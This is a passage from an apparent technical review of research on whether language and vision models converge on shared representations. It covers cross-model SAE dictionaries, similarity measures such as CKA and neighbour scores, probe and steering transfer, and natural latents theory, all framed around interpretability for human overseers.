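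Those two results partly follow from the training, which rewards agreement on which features are active and how strongly. Ognev and colleagues also tested whether the features mean the same thing across models, which the training doesn't reward. They had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description fitted. Descriptions that were clear for one model usually fitted the others too. But only about 11% of the descriptions met the researchers' standard of clarity, about the same as for the best dedicated SAEs, so this evidence covers a minority of the features.

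The models were less similar in what their features do. Scores for how clearly a description identified a feature had a correlation of 0.93 across models, but scores for whether changing the feature changed the output as described had a correlation of only 0.37. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function.

They also connected new models to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. The new models included Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different mechanism from the original four models, and Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from an unrelated developer. The dictionary explained each new model's activations 97% to 101% as well as a dedicated SAE did.

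### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Shared features would matter more to an overseer if models also used them the same way to reach their answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

They measured similarity with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, they subtracted the average activation from the activations for each problem, then took the dot product of every pair. CKA is the cosine similarity between two models' lists of dot products. It is near 1 when the same pairs of problems have similar activations in both models, and rotating or rescaling the activations does not change it.

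In the main comparison of 14 models, CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. One would expect the easier problems to have the higher average if models become alike because they all come to represent the world correctly. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which makes their activations more generic. Their evidence is a correlation in six models.

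The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, almost absent for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they offer this only as an explanation after the fact.

They also found that similarity falls sharply in later layers. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They call this drop a "generation gap", but both measurements were taken at the last token of the question, before the model wrote an answer. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on which layers are included.

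The third finding concerns whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger sample.

The experiment is too weak to support Usama and Chang's conclusion that the shared information plays almost no part in producing answers. The probe barely beat guessing, so there was little shared information to remove. Information that indicates an answer is probably right may also differ from the information that produces the answer, so removing the first could leave the answer unchanged.

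Their control with untrained networks is more informative. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and a comparison of nearest neighbours also found the untrained networks more similar. Much of the similarity that CKA detects must therefore come from the shared architecture and input text, so a high CKA is poor evidence that two models have learned the same concepts.

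### Reading a concept and steering with it

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can point in different directions. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations average (4, 4) for true statements and (2, 2) for false ones. A steering vector equal to the difference between these averages, (2, 2), weights both units equally. But if the first unit varies much more than the second within each group, a good probe will rely mostly on the second. With variances of 9 and 1, the best probe weights are in the ratio 1 to 9.

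Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ measures how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

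In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and directions between the two steered better. In most models, that advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

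They then transferred both kinds of direction between models, using linear maps fitted on Wikipedia sentences. Applying model A's probe to model B requires a map that translates B's activations into A's space, and steering B with A's vector requires a second map that translates the vector into B's space.

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% has an AUROC of 0.89. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. By this test, the models are more similar in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be used to change behaviour.

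Sadeghi and Becker treat this as a tendency, which is all the evidence supports. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they fixed in advance, and all 12 come from the same three models. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, probes did better in nine comparisons instead of 11. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than they fitted Wikipedia, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

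A transferred vector can also steer a model without resembling that model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen were roughly at right angles to Gemma's, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own vector did.

### Which features, and in which models?

The best evidence that models share features is for grammar and format, common words, and broad topics. Chen and colleagues sorted the SAE features of GPT-2 small into structural and semantic features by rewriting sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both versions, while a feature for food is active only in the first. Structural features usually transferred well to GPT-2 medium, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well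 or badly. One possible reason is that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

More abstract features can be shared too, but they are harder to find. Ognev and colleagues searched their dictionary for 13 families of concepts that earlier research had reported. A feature passed only if it responded to its concept in all four models and the texts that activated it most fit the concept. Six candidates passed, including one that responds to evaluative language in two human languages. Most failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. The researchers could also use some features to steer every model towards the same concept, but never features that only detect a particular token.

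An overseer should therefore expect a probe for a broad concept to transfer between models more reliably than a rare, specific feature. Even when a feature transfers, it may not have the same effect on behaviour in the second model.

The choice of models limits how far these results generalise. Kim and colleagues kept only models whose activations a linear map could match to Llama's, and then found that nearly linear adapters connect them. The success with OLMo shows that a new model family can be added to a finished system, but OLMo had also passed the screening. The results cover four of the nine candidates and close relatives of the models they kept. Kim and colleagues say that they studied only compatible models, although the word "universal" in the system's name suggests a broader result.

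A model that fails the screening may still share concepts with the others. Gemma-3-4B matched only 1% of texts, but another Gemma 3 model shared a dictionary with three other model families with little loss, and probes transferred well to and from Gemma-3-12B. These Gemma models differ in size, and the researchers read them at different depths, so the results don't directly contradict one another. Still, the linear matching test probably missed structure that Gemma shares with the other models. There is less evidence either way for Phi, Mistral, Yi and Apertus.

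The models in these studies also have much in common. They are all openly available, have broadly similar designs and no more than 72 billion parameters, and learned to predict text, much of it from the web. As with the embedding models, the features they share may simply come from that text. Comparing language models with networks that learned from images helps test this.

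## Do vision and language models arrive at the same representation?

A network trained only on images isn't trained on the web text that language models share. If its activations still correspond to a language model's, shared text can't be the reason. The correspondence might come from the world that both photos and sentences describe, but it might also come from people's choices about what to photograph and how to label the photos.

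### One linear layer from images to text

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used a single linear layer to connect frozen image networks to GPT-J, a frozen language model with six billion parameters trained only on text. The layer turns an image network's activations into vectors like those GPT-J normally receives for tokens, so the picture takes the place of the opening words of a text. The researchers trained only this layer, on about three million captioned web images. They then gave GPT-J new pictures, each followed by the words "A picture of", and let it continue the text.

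The image networks differed in how much human language their training involved. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, NF-ResNet50 to sort photos into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and BEIT to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or text. An NF-ResNet50 with random weights served as a control.

| Image network | Caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animal named correctly |
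|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| No image at all | – | 37.0% | – |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that also appear in human captions of the same picture. By this measure, all three trained networks, even BEIT, gave GPT-J a good deal of information about the pictures. The results on questions about pictures were less encouraging. GPT-J got 37.0% of them right with no image, just by giving likely answers. CLIP's activations added only about 3 percentage points, and BEIT's made the answers worse. The linear layer was probably not the main obstacle, because when the researchers also trained the image network and added trainable parts to GPT-J, the system scored 47.5 on captions and 41.5% on questions, much the same as CLIP with the linear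 layer.

Broad categories carried over better than exact ones. GPT-J rarely named the right animal from BEIT's activations, but its wrong answers were usually close, such as "rabbit" for a squirrel. The wrong and correct animals averaged about 0.8 for all three networks on a scale of how close two words are in a taxonomy of meanings. In a set of 85 properties such as claws and stripes, the wrong animals named from BEIT's activations shared 62% with the correct ones.

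The fine detail was already hard to find in BEIT's activations, where linear probes also did poorly at exact categories. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT trained further on labelled photos, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. This version had learned from the labels to separate animals that look alike but have different names.

One possible objection to these results is that a linear layer with thousands of inputs might learn to send each kind of object to the right word separately, just as Smith and colleagues' matrix could assign any colour to any digit. Success on kinds of object that never appeared in training would rule this out.

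Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, ran such a test in the opposite direction. They fitted a linear map from a language model's activations for descriptions of some classes to DINOv2's activations for photos of them, then used it to classify photos from other classes. Across four datasets covering animals, birds, aircraft and a wide range of other things, accuracy averaged 45.0% with the best language model. Replacing the descriptions with arbitrary codes, one for each class, reduced accuracy to 4.5%, close to guessing. So the way the language model arranged the classes helped predict where DINOv2 would put unfamiliar ones, which is better evidence of a shared arrangement than good captions for familiar objects.

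### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Language models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning also did better in Ruthardt and colleagues' experiment, with a correlation of 0.77. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had predicted such a trend. It proposes that as networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or something else. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave because the hypothesis likens photos and sentences to the shadows of real things, which are all that the prisoners in the cave can see.

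"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under their assumptions, training makes the dot product of the activations for observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

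log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Suppose a cat appears in 10% of moments, a sofa in 10%, and the two together in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of moments, so the ratio of actual to expected is 2 and the dot product is log 2, about 0.69. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, so an image network and a text network would have the same dot products. Ignoring the constant, their activations could differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

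Real pictures and sentences don't match up this way. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that no picture clearly expresses a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which two networks' representations match only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects on philosophical grounds that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This objection applies more to the wording of the convergence claim than to the experiments, which test whether networks' representations become more like one another.

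### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model take different inputs and have different units, so Huh and colleagues compared them through captioned photos. They gave each photo to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then checked whether the same items were close together in both. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the share of an item's k closest neighbours on which the two models agree, averaged over all items:

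score = average over i of |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

V(i) and L(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in the vision model and the language model, and the bars denote the number of items the two sets share.

Take six captioned photos, three of animals and three of vehicles, and look only at the single closest neighbour, so that k = 1.

| Item | Closest in vision model | Closest in language model | Match |
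|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | dog | dog | yes |
| dog | wolf | cat | no |
| cat | dog | dog | yes |
| lorry | bus | bus | yes |
| bus | lorry | taxi | no |
| taxi | bus | bus | yes |

Four of the six match, so the score is 0.67. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1) for n items, which here is 1/5 = 0.2. With k = 2, if both models place animals far from vehicles, each animal's two closest neighbours are the other two animals, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles. The score is then 1, and it no longer shows the disagreement over whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat.

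Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Usama and Chang used to compare language models, takes account of every pair of items. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the two models' centred dot products for items i and j, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA therefore depends on how each model relates even very different things. Huh and colleagues' example is an orange and Bill Gates. They found only a weak trend with CKA and preferred the neighbour score, because they did not think such comparisons mattered much.

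"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models by how many of each image's 10 nearest neighbours they shared. The models that did well on more of 19 tasks were also more similar to one another. The paper then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Among the vision models, CLIP, which had learned from captions, shared the most neighbours with the language models. In another test, more detailed captions increased the overlap.

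The highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

### How size inflates similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can raise a similarity score, and more capable models are usually larger.

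One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Even if the activations of two networks are pure noise, some units in one will correlate with some in the other by chance, and CKA adds up these correlations. For networks with d units per layer and n inputs, the CKA expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in Huh and colleagues' comparison, so the wider models had a considerable advantage. The neighbour score is affected much less, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

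The other cause is the models' depth. Researchers don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while models with 24 and 32 layers give 768. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs. They reassign the captions at random, so that photos no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. Doing this a few hundred times shows how high the best score gets when there is no real correspondence. They then set a cut-off c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

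calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c

If the raw score is 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say that convergence in the overall arrangement "largely disappears", which is a little strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45.

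### From a thousand photos to 15 million

In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the set, and they need not be very similar to the item. If the set contains only a few cars, both models will group them together because nothing else is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in sets of one million and then 15 million captioned images.

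With more candidates, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models often found different ones. For a photo of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model, working from the captions, might find the same make of car in any pose. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the score at k = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches left in the larger sets were near-duplicate photos that the researchers' filter had missed.

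Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The task was therefore still possible, and something about comparing images with text caused the collapse. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues answer that models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail, which is a fair objection to full convergence.

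The score held steady when k was always 1% of the set, which is 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million. At that level of detail, the models still agreed on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues' "local" neighbourhoods, ten items out of 1,024, were equally broad.

They also checked the claim that better language models are more like vision models. With a million items, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the set. In the original small set, recent language models' agreement with DINOv2 no longer rose with their ability, as measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued with two tests closer to plain text prediction. The vision models in all these comparisons were DINOv2 models, so better vision models might change the result.

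Short captions leave out much of what a photo shows, which could explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photos with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions made the models' representations more similar, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% as high as between two vision models. A stricter measure, which ranks the distances between photos and compares the two rankings, was only 51% to 58% as high as between two vision models.

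They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Within single ImageNet classes, the rankings from vision and language models agreed 77% to 85% as well as rankings from different vision models did. This relative agreement was higher than for the whole set of photos, so by this measure the models don't differ most in the details within a class.

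### Neighbours and distances

Gröger and colleagues' neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while their other main measure, CKA, covers the whole set and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding local measurements that depend on exact distances and whole-set measurements that ignore them.

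For a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances, they used the *minimum spanning tree*. This is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. To add distances to either measure, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

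Calibrated agreement on neighbours and on tree links generally rose with model size across the same 1,024 items and 204 pairs of models. When the scores also took distances into account, the neighbour score fell to 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. The tree score fell by almost the same proportions. You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

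The tree score is less global than the word "globally" suggests, because links between items and their closest neighbours always belong to the minimum spanning tree and make up at least half of it. This helps explain why the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.97. The fall to 6% is also partly due to the formula, because at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of only 1% removes nearly two-thirds of a link's weight. Better evidence is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. The same happened in a comparison of video with text.

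### Concepts defined by their effect on output

All of these measures compare where models place photos and captions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compare the directions that make models produce particular words. For each word, they find the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce it, at that point in the text or later:

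v = Jᵀu

The vector u holds the weights that the output layer uses to score the word. The matrix J, called a *Jacobian*, measures how a small change in the layer's activation changes the final layer's activation, averaged over many texts. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the final layer computes h₁ and 2h₁ + h₂. If the word's score is the sum of those two numbers, it equals 3h₁ + h₂, so v is (3, 1).

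Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation (possibly with a reflection) between two models' word directions using some of the words, then tested it on others. Between language models from different families, the rotation worked nearly as well as the best unrestricted linear map. Steering a model towards a word has side effects, such as making "puppy" more likely along with "dog". In late layers, the side effects of the rotated directions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the model's own directions, compared with 0.78 for the unrestricted map.

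They then used directions from language models to change the output of models that process images.

- **A model that answers questions about images.** The researchers put two dog photos side by side and gave them to Qwen3-VL. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to one half of the picture. Over a range of such swaps, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half 92% of the time. With its own directions the figure was 100%, and with a rotation fitted on mismatched words it was zero.
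- **An image generator.** Rotated directions made SDXL draw a different object from the one in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its own directions.
- **Image classifiers trained without text.** The researchers took 19 networks that had learned only to sort ImageNet photos into numbered classes and paired each with 23 language models. In all 437 pairs, each model's directions could steer the other towards classes that the rotation had not been fitted on.

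The first two tests are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because Qwen3-VL and SDXL had both learned from images paired with text. Some of the effect in Qwen3-VL also did not depend on the picture, since the same change made the model name the new object 26% to 38% of the time when the picture was blank or showed something unrelated.

The effect was much smaller with the classifiers, which are the better test. A language model's direction raised the target class 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. A classifier's direction had 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction when transferred the other way. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. The target rose above all of these related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Much of what the rotation transferred was therefore the broad category, as with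 BEIT's animals.

The method failed for DINOv2, which learned without labels. It also failed for the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP2 once the researchers removed what the text encoders could explain. They infer that the method requires a model trained with words or named categories. An ImageNet classifier never processes text, but people chose its 1,000 classes, and those choices may account for part of its agreement with language models.

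### Matching images to words without pairs

Most of this work, apart from its steering tests, uses captions to measure agreement that already exists. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to recover the correspondence between images and language without captions. Their method uses the same idea as mini-vec2vec's cluster matching, but matches groups of photos to words.

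For each class, the researchers averaged a vision model's activations over the photos and a language model's activations over several short descriptions. They then looked for the assignment of words to photo groups that made the distances between classes most similar in the two models. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough to check them all. DINOv2 did best, with 80% of classes matched correctly on one set of photos and 100% on another. Most of the other vision models also did better than the 10% expected by chance.

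Matching larger numbers of classes worked only for some groups. Schnaus and colleagues used the true labels to pick the groups of classes whose distances agreed best across the two models. Within these groups, matching could be accurate for up to about 40 classes. Such groups therefore exist, but finding them this way requires labels. The search also becomes slow, because doubling the number of classes multiplies the computation by about 32.

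In a test without any labelled photos, an algorithm sorted CIFAR-10 photos into ten groups, which were then matched to the ten class names. The best combination of models classified 51% of the photos correctly, and other combinations 27% to 45%. These results are well above the 10% expected by chance but far below those of an ordinary trained classifier. Because the classes are as different as ships and frogs, matching them requires only coarse agreement between the vision and language representations.

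### Where the findings conflict

Much of the dispute is about how to describe the same findings. Gröger et al., You et al. and Koepke et al. all find that vision and language models share neighbours well above chance when a neighbourhood covers about 1% of the items. Only Koepke et al. tested much smaller neighbourhoods, where the agreement nearly vanished. The other two groups' results don't contradict this or show that the models converge on fine detail.

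Huh and colleagues expect agreement between vision and language models to keep growing as models improve, but Koepke and colleagues find that it has levelled off for recent language models on most of their tests. Ruthardt and colleagues' correlation doesn't resolve this disagreement, because they fitted a linear map before measuring. A better language model might contain more visual information that such a map can use, yet share no more neighbours with a vision model.

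Murphy and Brostow's rotation may be consistent with the finding that distances don't agree, even though an exact rotation would leave all distances unchanged. Their rotation is only approximate, and it relates the directions that models trained to name things use to produce words, whereas the other studies compared activations for photos and captions. The rotation also failed for some models, including DINOv2, the vision model in Koepke and colleagues' main experiments.

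### What coarse agreement means for translation

A concept may be translatable between two models even if their neighbour score is low. Suppose a vision model and a language model each have one unit for a car's pose and another for its make. In the vision model, car A is at (0, 0). Car B has the same pose but a different make and is at (0, 1), while car C has the same make but a different pose and is at (2, 0), so B is closest to A. In the language model, A is at (0, 0), B is at (0, 2) and C is at (1, 0), so C is closest to A. A linear map that halves the first number and doubles the second still converts the vision model's coordinates exactly into the language model's. Both models contain both concepts and differ only in how much each concept contributes to distance.

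This may partly explain why one linear layer can produce usable captions even though the two kinds of model share so few close neighbours. But no map can recover a pose that the caption never mentioned, and neighbour scores can't distinguish missing information from information that is only weighted differently. A linear probe for the particular concept, tested on held-out examples, can help to tell the two apart.

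Some photos are also easier to translate than others. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, found the photos on which four vision models agreed most and least. The vision models' agreement with language models was up to twice as high for the photos they agreed on most. A concept that varies between vision models is therefore a poor candidate for translation into text. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the easy photos have in common.

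Language models learn from human writing, so a vision model that matches a language model at the level of broad categories probably shares many of the categories that people write about, although this doesn't directly compare the vision model with people's judgements. An overseer could reasonably expect to find categories such as "jewel" or "vault" in such a model. The broad match doesn't show whether the model separates a diamond from a glass copy, which would need to be tested on pairs of photos that differ only in that respect.

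## When must two systems' concepts translate?

Experiments on stitching and neighbours compare particular networks, and their results may not hold for other models or for people. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask when a translation is guaranteed. They prove that if two agents make the same predictions and explain them in a certain way, some concepts of one agent can always be recovered from the other's hidden variables, whatever those variables are. The agents could be two networks, two people, or a person and an AI.

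### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both model two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they use different hidden variables to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas in a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. X₁ is the exact state of the molecules in one small region, and X₂ is the exact state of those in another region some distance away. Fast molecules in one region suggest fast molecules in the other. But once Bob knows the temperature, he learns nothing more about one region by inspecting the other. A variable, such as temperature here, *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value.

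Alice can also estimate the temperature very accurately from either region alone. A variable R is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that is both mediating and redundant is a *natural latent* ("latent" is the statistical term for a hidden variable).

Many variables have only one of these properties. A list of every molecule's position and speed mediates, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from one region alone. Whether the gas is above 20 °C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two regions still share information about the exact temperature.

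### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be Bob's mediator and R be Alice's redundant variable, which for simplicity is either "hot" or "cold". The proof for two observables takes four steps.

1. Alice can compute R from X₁ with f₁ or from X₂ with f₂, and the two answers always agree.
2. Suppose M has the value m. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one of the observables.
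3. Let p be the probability, given m, that f₁(X₁) is "hot". Since the answers always agree, p is also the probability that f₂(X₂) is "hot", and the probability that both are. But by independence, the probability that both are "hot" is p × p. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.
4. Each value of M therefore leaves only one possible value of R, so R is a function of M.

The same argument works when R has more than two values. It doesn't depend on what M looks like. Bob might use the average energy of the molecules, or thousands of numbers that Alice wouldn't recognise.

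Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that if Alice's variable mediates and is guaranteed to be computable from any mediator Bob might choose, then it is a natural latent. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which mediates because it is fixed once he knows it and so cannot vary with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. The converse needs the condition that Alice's variable mediates, because a constant can be computed from anything but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

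### The approximate version and the coin flips

Real concepts seldom meet these conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of *entropy*, or uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The approximate theorem can be written as

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

H(R | M) is the average uncertainty about R once M is known. I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once M is known, so it is zero if M is a perfect mediator. The last two terms are zero if R is perfectly redundant.

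*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof of the theorem in this language. The argument for the bound starts with someone who knows M and then learns X₁, which leaves them with at most H(R | X₁) of uncertainty about R. What they learned about R from X₁ must be information that X₁ shares with X₂, which is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M), or information that X₂ lacks, which is at most H(R | X₂).

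Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which here shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is a perfect mediator because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The majority in the first batch is a nearly redundant variable because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

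Almost all this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about 0.03, and the bias has about a 6% chance of being that close to one half. In those cases, the majority side is uncertain by nearly one bit, so they add about 0.06 bits to the average.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's general bound, which counts the redundancy error twice, the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately, as in the formula above, reduces this to 0.058 bits. Either way, someone who knew the bias could nearly always name the majority.

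The average error can be small even when the AI's variables miss a serious failure. Suppose thieves take the diamond from the vault in one case out of 100. The uncertainty about whether it is gone is then only 0.08 bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits would hold even if the AI's variables carried no information about the theft. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low remaining entropy may not mean that a variable is "approximately determined" in other senses. An overseer who cares about rare events would need a much tighter bound, or one that covers those events separately.

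### Which way the guarantee runs

Now suppose Alice is a human overseer and Bob is an AI, and one of Alice's concepts is a natural latent over two observables. If the AI makes the same predictions about those observables and has hidden variables that mediate between them, then those variables determine her concept. The AI may model the gas in far more detail than she does, but its model still determines the temperature.

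The proof in this direction uses only the redundancy of Alice's concept, so many everyday concepts may qualify even though, like "above 20 °C", they leave much unexplained.

The AI's own concepts have no such guarantee unless they are also redundant. If the AI tracks the position of one molecule, Alice can't recover it from the temperature. But suppose the AI has a natural latent that people have no word for. If people make the same predictions and have a mediator of their own, they already have the information that determines the AI's latent. When both agents' variables are natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this as a way to connect a network's internals with those of a human's model, which could otherwise be entirely different.

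However, this is translation only in the weakest sense, the sense in which a photo's pixels already contain "cat". The theorem would still hold if Bob's mediator were X₁ itself, in which case he would have stored the raw state of one region and would have no concept of temperature.

### Do the agents make the same predictions?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give every observation exactly the same probability. This assumption fails when an AI predicts better than people do, which is when an overseer would particularly want a translation. In the online discussion of the theorem, one reader points out that under an approximate version, an AI's concepts would have to correspond approximately to people's wherever the AI predicts only slightly better than they do. Wentworth agrees, but says that the theorem is not always robust when the predictions agree only approximately.

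*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel takes in a million random bits and sends out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain.

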